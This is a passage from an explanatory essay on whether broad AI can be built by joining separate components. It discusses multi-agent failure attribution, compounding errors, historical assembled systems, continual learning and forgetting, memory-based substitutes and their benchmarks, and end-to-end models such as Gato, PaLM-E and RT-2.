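The same problem affects present-day agents, in which several language models pass work to each other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues examined failures from 127 such systems. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Better records help, as Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which tested methods on 220 failures. The methods were given a description of the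 system and everything each component had received and produced. With this information, the default method found the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. Without the description and the inputs, it found the decisive step only 17% of the time. Even a method that could rerun the system from the suspected step found the decisive step only 33.3% of the time.

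Newer models do better on part of the 2025 collection. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases and the right step in 25% to 52%, with the lower step scores on long records. The two test sets seem to have held only about 63 and 28 cases, so a few answers could shift these figures by several points. The study also found that small models often contain the answer without giving it. A simple statistical readout of one model's internal activity picked the right step in 48% of the short records, while the model's own answers were right in 13%. Better methods of extracting this information may therefore reduce some of the difficulty.

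### Counting links and errors

Two short calculations often appear in arguments about joining, and both are easy to over-read.

Linking each of *n* parts directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each part has *n* − 1 partners and each link joins two parts. If one part serves as a hub and the others connect only to it, *n* − 1 links are enough.

| Parts | Links between every pair | Links through a hub | Possible groups of two or more |
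|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 1,013 |

The calculation shows why connecting every part to every other soon takes a lot of work, since each link needs an agreed format, tests and someone to maintain it. It does not show how hard any one link is. Many pairs never need to communicate, and one awkward link can take more work than all the others together. A hub also does not stop the parts from affecting each other. A gripper that blocks the camera's view interferes with perception even if no message passes between them. The last column counts every combination of parts that could interfere in this way, which is 2ⁿ − *n* − 1. This is closer to what worried Thórisson, although most of the combinations will be harmless.

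His own systems already used a kind of hub. Modules posted their results on shared "whiteboards", and other modules picked up what they needed. This did not make the approach work, but a whiteboard can only store messages. The best reason to think that his experience might not apply to current systems is Helm-Burger's point that using a language model as the hub makes a difference. But most of what passes through such a hub has to be in words or images, which can convey that the kettle is hot much better than how hard each finger should press.

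The other calculation concerns errors. If making tea involves 50 handoffs between parts, each handoff succeeds 99% of the time, and any error ruins the tea, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the system catches and repairs four in five errors, the effective failure rate per handoff falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

Both figures assume that the handoffs are independent, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at the others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and states this assumption. Real errors tend to cluster. If a badly adjusted camera causes most of them, they fall in the same few attempts, and more than 61% of attempts succeed at the same average error rate. If all the errors fall in one attempt out of a hundred, 99% succeed.

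The error rate can also rise during a task, making the results worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best open model tested had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

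A long chain of handoffs needs very high reliability or good repair. Errors compound in the same way over 50 steps inside a single network, so this is not an argument against joining in particular. Repair is possible only if the system notices the error in time and the error is reversible. A robot can try again after missing the kettle's handle, but not after pouring boiling water over the counter. OK-Robot had no error detection. According to its paper, three modules that each work 80% of the time can give an overall success rate below 60%. Multiplying the three rates gives 51%.

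Repair can work very well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system collected at least three answers for each move and chose among them by vote. At 99% reliability per move and without repair, it would have had almost no chance of doing this. But each move had a known right answer and asking again took only computing time, and few steps in a kitchen meet both conditions.

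### Five assembled systems

Researchers have tried to assemble broad intelligence by hand since the 1960s. Five well-known attempts had different weaknesses, and difficulty joining the parts was not always the main one.

Shakey, which SRI in California built between 1966 and 1972, joined a camera, touch sensors, a store of logical statements about its surroundings, a planner and routines for driving its wheels. It could also save a finished plan in general form and reuse pieces of it, so it had a crude version of all four parts. When it had to push a block off a platform it could not reach, it planned to push a ramp into place first. It did this in specially prepared rooms. Brooks mentions large blocks and wedges, matt paint in a different colour on each side, and carefully controlled lighting. Weak perception was the main limit, but the rooms also hid a problem in joining the parts, because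 they made it unusually easy to turn an image into the logical statements the planner required.

Soar, the cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started in the early 1980s, joins a working memory to a large set of if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar treats this as a problem to solve and saves the result as a new rule. In a US military exercise in 1997, a Soar program with more than 5,000 rules flew simulated aircraft on hundreds of missions over two days. People had written those rules from what experts told them, and a different job would have needed thousands more, so the main limit was lack of knowledge. But Soar is also an unusually clear example of two sound parts interfering with each other. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom described "expensive chunks", learned rules that took so long to compare with working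 memory that learning could make the system slower. To prevent this, they restricted what the rules could express.

**CALO** was an office assistant that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2003 to 2008. SRI led more than 300 researchers at about 25 institutions, who joined speech recognition, planning and several kinds of learning to a user's email, calendar, documents and meetings. The project produced a working prototype and several companies, the best known of which made Siri. The original Siri was much narrower than CALO and mainly connected spoken requests to a set of online services. Difficulty joining the parts is more likely to have held back CALO than any of the other four systems, because so many teams had to make their software work together. But language understanding was also poor at the time, and would probably have kept the assistant narrow even if the parts had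 worked together perfectly.

Spaun, the simulated brain from Eliasmith's laboratory, was held back more by lack of knowledge and very slow computing than by problems joining its parts. The original version, published in 2012, had 2.5 million simulated neurons. It read handwritten digits and answered by drawing with a simulated arm. All its parts exchanged compressed vectors of the same general kind, so mismatched representations were hardly a problem, and it could switch between its eight tasks without anyone changing the model. But it knew about little except digits and those tasks, and simulating one second of its activity took about two and a half hours.

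**OpenCog**, the open-source project that Goertzel and his colleagues launched in 2008, made the most direct attempt at Thórisson's transversal functions. A logical reasoner, a learner that evolved small programs, and a mechanism that directed attention by adjusting each item's importance all shared one store of knowledge. People used OpenCog to control virtual pets and game characters, manage conversation for humanoid robots, and analyse genetic data. It never produced the jump in ability that Goertzel expected from a complete system. Difficulty joining the parts was one limit, and around 2020 the developers began a full rewrite, partly so that the store could grow much larger and the different methods could share one programming language. The parts were also weak. OpenCog relied on other software to turn images into symbols, and its reasoner faced far more possible conclusions than it could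 search.

### Would stronger parts have made the difference?

Supporters of assembly can reply that the old parts were far weaker than today's. Current models can recognise objects in cluttered rooms under ordinary light. They have absorbed far more general knowledge than Soar's rule-writers could have entered by hand, and they can follow an email or a meeting much better than CALO could. On this view, the old projects show only that a system assembled from weak parts performs badly.

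The error formula gives some support to this reply. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a system has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, or 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An assembled system could therefore look hopeless for decades and then improve quickly once its parts passed a certain quality. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, a version of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while strong models that answered directly failed at four. The task was adding up numbers, so the results are weak evidence of how well separate modules work together, but they do show that a weak part can give a misleading picture of the whole system.

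The reply explains Shakey's limits well and CALO's reasonably well. It explains Soar's expensive chunks less well, because they arose from how learning and memory interacted. And if a language model now supplies the broad knowledge that Soar and Spaun lacked, we have the same reason as before to doubt how much of the generality comes from combining the parts.

Improving the individual parts also does little to address Thórisson's point about learning. A language model can save a note about the kettle's loose handle, but a separate grasping network does not receive that note as input. The network will grip the kettle exactly as before unless the note changes the commands it receives or someone retrains it.

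## The case that online learning is still missing

The robot could not do that retraining by itself. A network normally stops learning when its developer puts it to use, and some prominent researchers think the first premise of the component-assembly argument is false for this reason.

During training, a program compares the network's output with a target, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this until the results are good enough. The developer then saves the weights and runs copies of them for customers, without the program that adjusted them.

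Developers have practical reasons to leave that program switched off. Training takes much more memory and computation than running the same network. Millions of people may share one set of weights, so a correction from one of them would change the model for all the others. Often nobody can supply the right answer, so the network would have to learn from its own unchecked output. Tests done before release are also poor evidence of how a model will behave after its weights change.

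Most current agents learn only by changing what their software stores outside the model, such as memory files. The dispute is over whether that is enough.

### Forgetting old skills

Leaving the training program running would not solve the problem. For example, suppose a network with only two weights sets the robot's grip force as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 for any kettle and *x*₂ is 1 only if the kettle is full. A full kettle needs a force of 8 and an empty one needs 2. Both weights start at zero.

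The robot first trains on full kettles. Both inputs are 1, so both weights rise equally, to 4. Then it trains on empty kettles. Now *x*₂ is 0, so *w*₂ doesn't contribute to the error and stays at 4, while *w*₁ falls to 2. The robot now holds empty kettles perfectly, but it grips a full one with a force of 6 and drops it.

| Training so far | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Force on a full kettle (needs 8) | Force on an empty kettle (needs 2) |
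|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full kettles only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Full, then empty | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Full and empty, alternating | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The last row shows that the same network could perform both skills. Training on empty kettles alone damaged the earlier skill because nothing in the current examples penalised that damage. This is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Each weight in a large network contributes to many skills, so learning one skill can damage another that seems unrelated.

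Researchers have several partial remedies. They can use replay, which mixes stored old examples with the new ones, as in the alternating row of the table. They can also penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, add new units for each new task, or freeze the main network and train a small set of extra weights beside it. All of these have drawbacks. Replay requires examples of everything worth remembering, and a household robot does not store the text that its language model learned from. Penalties make the network harder to change as the list of protected skills grows. With separate sets of extra weights, the system has to work out which set it needs.

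### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues measured it in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and published a fuller study in *Nature* in 2024. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart before moving on to another pair.

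The network reached about 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. Each score is for the task it had just trained on, so forgetting does not explain the drop. Over time, more of its units stopped responding to any input or came to duplicate each other, and many weights grew so large that further training had little effect on them.

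A fresh network learns well partly because its small, random starting weights give it a wide variety of units to build on. Ordinary training supplies that variety only at the start, but *continual backpropagation* keeps renewing it. After each ordinary training step, the method updates a usefulness score for every unit, a running average of how strongly the unit responds multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. It then replaces a tiny fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores. Each replacement gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that it doesn't immediately disturb the rest of the network. The method protects new units for a period, since they would otherwise score badly and soon be replaced themselves. With 1,000 units and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, it replaces one unit every hundred steps.

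This kept the network learning throughout the long sequences of image tasks and also worked in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment. But the networks were tiny compared with a language model, and a simpler method, a penalty on large weights, also removed much of the problem. Continual backpropagation also does nothing directly to protect old skills. It could even harm a rarely used skill, because a unit that matters only during a kitchen fire would score very low after a year without one.

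### The big world hypothesis

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base the project on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always an approximation, so the agent has to keep revising it. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Sutton also finds it odd that the field needs the term "continual learning", since he considers it just learning.

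He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent, and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

The hypothesis is a good reason to think that training before release cannot cover everything. For example, nobody's training data includes the sticking cupboard door in one particular kitchen. The hypothesis is a weaker reason to think that the weights have to change, because an agent can also update what it knows by writing a note about the door. It also doesn't establish how often the agent has to update what it knows.

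Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This might work because a network that always has spare units could learn new things in them without changing the old ones. But ordinary training also changes units already in use, so the cure needs more than replacing units. The published evidence comes from networks far smaller than the one Oak Lab wants to build. I would treat the claim as a research bet by someone with an unusually good record.

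### An assistant who never gets better

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more practical argument in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent around a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. The models did not improve with use. A human assistant might begin no better, but she would improve with each correction and choose new clips based on which earlier ones did well.

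Patel compared the usual substitute for online learning, improving the written instructions, to teaching the saxophone to one student after another. Each student tries to play, makes a mistake, and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the page to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. No student will play well from reading the instructions, however good they become.

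The comparison works better for the saxophone than for office work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, a sponsor message describes an assistant that reads his transcripts, consults a file of his preferences and sends him candidate clips, which is one of the jobs he had complained about. An advertisement is weak evidence, and he still reviews the clips himself, but it suggests that a stronger model with a preference file can do some of this work.

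In the same episode, Patel asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which builds open models, described a scenario in which models keep mastering whatever people turn into a test but don't generalise beyond it, and continual learning proves extremely hard. He thought this unlikely. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was the scenario to worry about. He said that people are amazed by each new model, but that it begins to feel dumb after a month or so. He also said that models' weakest areas, such as judgement and checking their own work, hold back their other abilities.

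### Hassabis on the missing breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, who is more sympathetic to current methods than Sutton, told Alex Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet on needing the breakthroughs. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of the final system.

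He wanted models to learn "out in the wild", and more deeply than by having a user's data in the context window. Ideally, experience would change the model itself, but that technique "has not been cracked yet". His best example of a system that had done it was AlphaZero, which improved by playing board games against itself. Games have clear rules and a definite winner, and he did not know whether the method would work in the messier real world.

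He gave a similar answer in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, where he called it "an open empirical question" whether scaling is enough for AGI. He would not be surprised if AGI still needed a few advances as large as the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

If Hassabis is right, general-purpose AI needs new discoveries. But by AGI he means a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, including the ability to come up with general relativity from what physicists knew in 1910. A system could fall well short of that and still do most of the cognitive work people do, possibly without the breakthroughs he has in mind.

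### Four substitutes for changing the weights

Written notes are the simplest substitute for online learning. In 2023, *CLIN* showed that an agent with a frozen language model could improve over repeated attempts at tasks in a simulated science world by revising a written memory. On repeated tasks it beat Reflexion, an agent that wrote down lessons from its failures, by 23 percentage points. Its memory also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points. *Engram*, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026), extends the idea to long research projects. One agent works until its context window is nearly full, saves its code and measurements in an archive, and writes a short digest of what it tried, what failed and what to try next. A new agent then uses the digest to continue the work. Robots controlled by general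 language models have also begun to practise and keep notes.

Notes cause errors when the agent draws too broad a lesson. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, give the example of an agent that sorts some numbers in descending order and writes "put larger numbers first". When the next request is for ascending order, the agent follows its note and gets the answer wrong. It then writes a second note with the opposite advice, but the first is still in the file and can mislead it again. They propose having a model reread each note after use and correct it against the original episode, so that this one becomes "larger first only if descending".

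Once there are too many notes to read, the agent depends on retrieval, which can miss a useful note because the wording or the situation looks different. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists three problems with a growing store: irrelevant results, bad entries that contaminate later work, and old lessons that do harm when the tasks change. The agent also has to recognize that a relevant note might exist before it can look for one. A person who has burned her hand on a kettle is careful with the next one without having to search her memory.

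A long context window avoids the search by keeping the whole history in the model's input. This can produce behaviour that looks like learning, because language models are good at picking up patterns from examples they are given. But the network itself doesn't change, so the model has to work out the pattern again from the record each time, and the improvement is lost if the record is removed.

Rereading a growing history also takes more and more computation. Suppose the tea robot records 20,000 tokens (small pieces of text) a day and its context window holds a million. The window fills in 50 days, and if the robot rereads its whole history once a day, it will have processed 25.5 million tokens by then to use one million. Software can save part of that work for reuse, but on day 51 the robot must still discard something. A person compresses her experience as she goes, so after a year of making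 tea she has forgotten nearly all the individual mornings but kept the skill.

Developers can also retrain the model periodically on records of its use. This does change the weights, and mixing old data with new reduces the risk of forgetting. The gap between updates can be short. *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), an anonymous explainer, reports that the coding tool Cursor has fresh training data from a new version of its model one and a half to two hours after releasing it. But Cursor has many users doing similar work. One household produces very little data about its kettle, and a company that pooled data from a million kitchens would learn about kettles in general rather than that particular one. Someone also has to decide which behaviour was good, check that the new version has lost nothing important, and handle records that people may prefer to keep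 private.

### Measuring whether agents improve

An agent that does well at the end of a long job may have learned along the way, or it may have been good from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish the two. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent may explore with up to 15 queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that learns the database's conventions early should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

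The other tasks are fixing bugs in a shared body of code, tracking radio transmitters, estimating patient survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. There are 301 problems in all. Each task has a hidden structure that the model could not have learned in training, and two or three specialists checked that someone could learn it from experience.

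Every system does each problem twice, once with its accumulated experience and once after a reset. The gain is the difference between the two rewards. To compare tasks, the researchers divide it by the room for improvement:

gain = (reward with experience − reward after reset) / (maximum reward − reward after reset)

An agent that scores 0.40 after a reset and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best result that Asawa and colleagues found was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window.

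| How the agent kept its experience | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notes that the model wrote itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval of facts (Mem0) | 20.2% | not tested |
| A playbook edited after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is right for total reward but less clear for gain, because Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4 and the margins of error are several points wide. ACE was the most expensive system in the study, at about $63 a run, and one of the least effective.

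The agents often read too much into their latest observations, or held on to an early wrong belief after feedback contradicted it. Stored notes sometimes made the agents perform worse. The top system learned a lot about sales and radio signals but almost nothing about patient survival, apparently because of misleading correlations. There is no human score yet, so nobody knows how close to 100% a good learner could come.

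The scores have risen only modestly since, but the results don't include the strongest current models. As of late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, with slightly revised figures and a top gain of 24.1%. In October, Xiao and colleagues reported 29.9% for GPT-5.5 with its full history and 31.7% with their self-correcting notes.

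Keeping everything works less well in a more realistic setting. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the six tasks together with 97 customer-service conversations at a bank. On a scale with a maximum of 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.130 with no history and only 0.168 with one long shared history. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with the shared history than with none. The paper then used a language model to sort experiences into groups and choose how to store each group, so that a model playing poker was no longer given records of bank complaints. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 0.464 and Opus 5 to 0.401, at roughly a third of the cost of the shared history. Better organisation can evidently recover a lot of learning without changing the weights.

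*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can reuse parts of old solutions. It compares purpose-built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, in which the answer to an early task is meant to help with a later one, with ordinary sequences that offer no such guarantee, and measures how much earlier experience helps. The purpose-built sequences showed clear differences between memory designs. In ordinary sequences and on separate test problems, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. On one set of coding problems, the best listed accuracy was 66.7% in the purpose-built sequence and 44.5% in the ordinary one. Measuring the gain from memory would require comparing each figure with the accuracy of the same agent without its memory.

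*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, is closer to Patel's complaint about the assistant. It has 120 jobs from 89 occupations. Each job has five assignments that build on one another, and the agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. These scores depend on skill at the work as well as learning, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from poor learning.

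All the systems in these results used a frozen language model. The results show that the substitutes for online learning leave a lot of room for improvement, but they don't show that changing the model's weights would work any better.

### A robot that learns while it plays

One small machine, which John Carmack showed in 2025, does change its weights as it acts. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, including Sutton and Carmack, 2026) describes it in full. A camera points at a screen showing an old Atari game. A computer runs a network that chooses one of 18 actions, and three motors push an ordinary joystick and its button. The computer detects when it has scored from patterns beside the picture. The machine costs less than $1,000 to build.

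The game keeps running while the network computes. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time to choose an action. The program sends each action, then does its learning before the next image arrives. It updates the weights every four frames, using both its latest experience and older examples from a replay store. Its working memory is a fading average of recent images and actions, which covers only a fraction of a second.

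The system learned all six games the researchers tried, each from about five and a half hours of play. They repeated each game four or five times, for about 145 hours in total, and never had to intervene.

They also moved trained networks to a second robot built to the same design. Performance fell in every game. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it because the new body's timing was slightly different. In two games, the researchers let the network carry on learning on the new body, and it improved. This is good evidence that robots benefit from learning in use, since even two robots of the same design differed enough to affect performance.

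So perception, control and online learning can work together in one machine, with a little working memory. But the robot learned each game separately, and the experiments did not test whether learning Pong would make it worse at *Ms. Pac-Man*. It also had a score as feedback and could lose thousands of times without breaking anything. The tea robot gets no running score and should not need hundreds of thousands of frames of practice with boiling water. Larger robot policies have also improved from their own experience, though their developers usually collect the experience first and train on it afterwards.

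### Must learning change the weights?

The best analogy for the view that a model can keep learning with frozen weights is an ordinary computer. Installing a new program lets the computer do something new without changing its processor. A frozen language model with a good enough store of notes might keep acquiring abilities in the same way. The results from sorted histories offer some support for this, and developers can also train a model in advance to use notes better. *SCLATE* (2026) trained a small model as it used standard memory software. The model then read 6.8 times fewer lines of files, and its pass rate on a well-known coding test rose by 16.7 percentage points. A model whose weights are frozen at release could therefore still be a much better learner than today's models.

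The analogy is weakest for skills that nobody can put into words. A program specifies every step for the processor, but a note about Pong might read "act slightly earlier" without specifying how much earlier, at which ball speed, or on which joystick. Learning those details from experience requires a mechanism that adjusts by small amounts.

The learning could happen outside the language model, though. Some of the stores that Philip and colleagues used hold statistical models that update with each new observation while the language model stays frozen. A tea robot could similarly have a small grip network that retrains overnight on the kettles it handled that day. The large model would keep its general knowledge, and the assembly argument would need only the sort of online learning that already works in the Atari robot. But Thórisson's old objection would still apply, because whatever the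 grip network learned would stay inside that module.

I think notes and well-organised histories may be enough for office work, but controlling a robot's body will require changing some weights. Hassabis and Sutton expect the central model itself to learn from experience. Nobody has properly compared this approach with substitutes such as notes. Asawa and colleagues say their benchmark accepts systems that change their weights, but they did not evaluate any. A fair comparison would give two copies of a model the same experience, let one keep notes and train the other, and then test both on the new task and their older abilities. If it tested only the new task, a model that learned a database but forgot how to write a letter would still score well.

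## Training one network on everything instead of joining parts

Hassabis and Sutton want the central model to do the learning. Many roboticists would go further and have one network do nearly everything else, developing its own internal connections as it trains on text, images and movements.

The usual argument for this view is historical. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Statistical methods beat speech recognisers built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods, such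 as search and learning, rather than their ideas of how they themselves think. Joining four mental parts through designed interfaces looks very much like what he warned against.

The essay supports learned connections better than it supports a single network. AlphaGo beat the best Go players by running trained networks inside a search procedure that people had written, so it joined two parts, both of which improved with more computation. Sutton's examples also come from areas with plenty of data or unlimited practice. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from a company that builds general-purpose robot models, calls the lesson "bitter-sweet" because a network can learn many things that nobody knows how to program, but only if someone has the data.

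Jang argued for this approach in robotics in a 2021 talk, *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots*, when he worked at Google. Suppose a programmer divides spreading jam on toast into scooping, depositing and spreading. The toaster might still be unplugged, the jar might be nearly empty, or the only slice left might be the end of the loaf with its crust facing up. Handling every such case in code would take something like a million lines. A network can learn to handle them from recordings of people doing so.

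Training can also find shortcuts that a designer would miss. A honeybee slows down for a landing by keeping the image of its target expanding at a constant rate, without working out where the target is, whereas a staged system would calculate the position first. Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics household challenges, assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. An engineer assembling a robot from parts would probably have included a force sensor and designed an interface for it.

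Jang conceded in 2021 that older control methods still beat end-to-end learning on some tasks. He had also seen a policy trained on a robot's recordings work less well after a colleague changed the software that moved the robot's joints, because the recordings reflected the old software. Although the network had learned its internal connections, it still had to match the hand-written program beneath it.

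### How words, pictures and movements become one sequence

To train one network on both text and a robot's experience, engineers turn both into tokens. DeepMind's 2022 network Gato used a simple scheme:

- **Text** becomes pieces of words, each with a number from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- **Images** become squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A small network turns each square into a vector of the same length as the vectors that represent word pieces.
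- **Joint positions and motor commands** become numbers between −1 and 1, rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Each level has its own token, numbered after the ones for text.

The tokens then go into a single line in order of time, with what the robot sensed followed by what it did, over and over. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁)

Here *s*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the network assigned to it given all earlier tokens. The switch *m*ₜ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, which Gato took as input but was not trained to predict.

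This formula doesn't specify how the sight of a kettle should affect the grip. If using a wet patch on the handle improves the network's prediction of the recorded movement, training strengthens the connection between the patch and the grip. The network therefore isn't limited by hand-designed interfaces. But it learns this connection only if the recordings include wet handles and people gripping them differently from dry ones.

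### Gato, PaLM-E and RT-2

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a network trained on recordings from 604 tasks, most of them games and simulated control problems. Gato used the same set of about 1.2 billion weights for every task. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 100 for the expert that supplied the recordings, it scored at least 50 on more than 450 of the tasks.

So one network could store many skills, but there was little sign that the skills helped each other. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. The researchers also held back four tasks, then had to fine-tune Gato on demonstrations of each because its context window of 1,024 tokens was too short for a useful demonstration. Gato's earlier training helped on some of these tasks but not on the Atari game *Boxing*, which the researchers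 thought looked too different from the rest of the data.

Google's *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2023) gave clearer evidence of transfer. It inserted vectors from images between the words of a trained language model's input. The model planned in words, and separate policies carried out each step, so control remained outside the network. Training on several robots' data along with images and text from the web produced better plans than training on one robot's data alone. The model also lost some of its language ability during this training, a case of catastrophic forgetting. A version with 12 billion weights lost about 87% of its original score on generating language, but the largest, with 562 billion, lost only about 4%.

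*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown, Carbajal and colleagues, 2023) put robot control in the same network as vision and language. It fine-tuned models that could already answer questions about photographs to output robot movements as well. Each movement was written as eight numbers: one for whether to stop, three for changes in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although it had not learned the phrase from any robot demonstration.

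The paper also compared ways of training RT-2. A version with 5 billion weights succeeded in 9% of the generalisation tests when it learned from robot data alone, and in 42% when it started from a model trained on the web. For a version with 55 billion weights, continuing to mix in web data during robot training raised success from 52% to 63%. Both comparisons favour training on everything. However, web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements, only how to apply the ones it already had to new objects and requests.

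### When kinds of data help or harm each other

Aghajanyan, Yu, Conneau and colleagues (2023) looked for a general rule in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They trained more than 250 models on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code, alone and in pairs. They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting tokens, and fitted this formula to the pairs:

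L(*N*, *D*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) = ½[L(*N*, *D*ᵢ) + L(*N*, *D*ⱼ)] − *C* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(|*D*ᵢ| + |*D*ⱼ|)^β

*N* is the number of weights, and |*D*ᵢ| and |*D*ⱼ| are the numbers of tokens of each kind. The term in square brackets adds the losses of two separate models, one for each kind of data, so half of it is the expected loss if mixing made no difference. *C* is the most that mixing can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the loss added because the two kinds of data compete for the same weights. The constants *A*, *B*, *C*, α and β differ between pairs of data types.

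The competition terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while *C* stays the same. Suppose *C* is 0.10, the two competition terms add up to 0.20, and both exponents are 0.5. The mixed model's loss is then 0.10 higher than the average loss of the separate models. With 16 times as many weights and 16 times as much data, the competition terms fall to a quarter of their size, or 0.05, and the mixed model's loss is 0.05 lower than the average. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the mixed model's loss would fall below the average at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens, and the loss of a model with 30 billion weights did.

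PaLM-E fits this pattern, since the largest version lost far less language ability than the small one. But the formula is a limited guide to robots because it describes the average over both kinds of data, which can improve even when results on one kind get worse. A household robot that moved more smoothly but understood fewer requests might be no more useful. The seven kinds of data also didn't include robot movement, which is much scarcer than text.

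### Protecting a language model from its robot training

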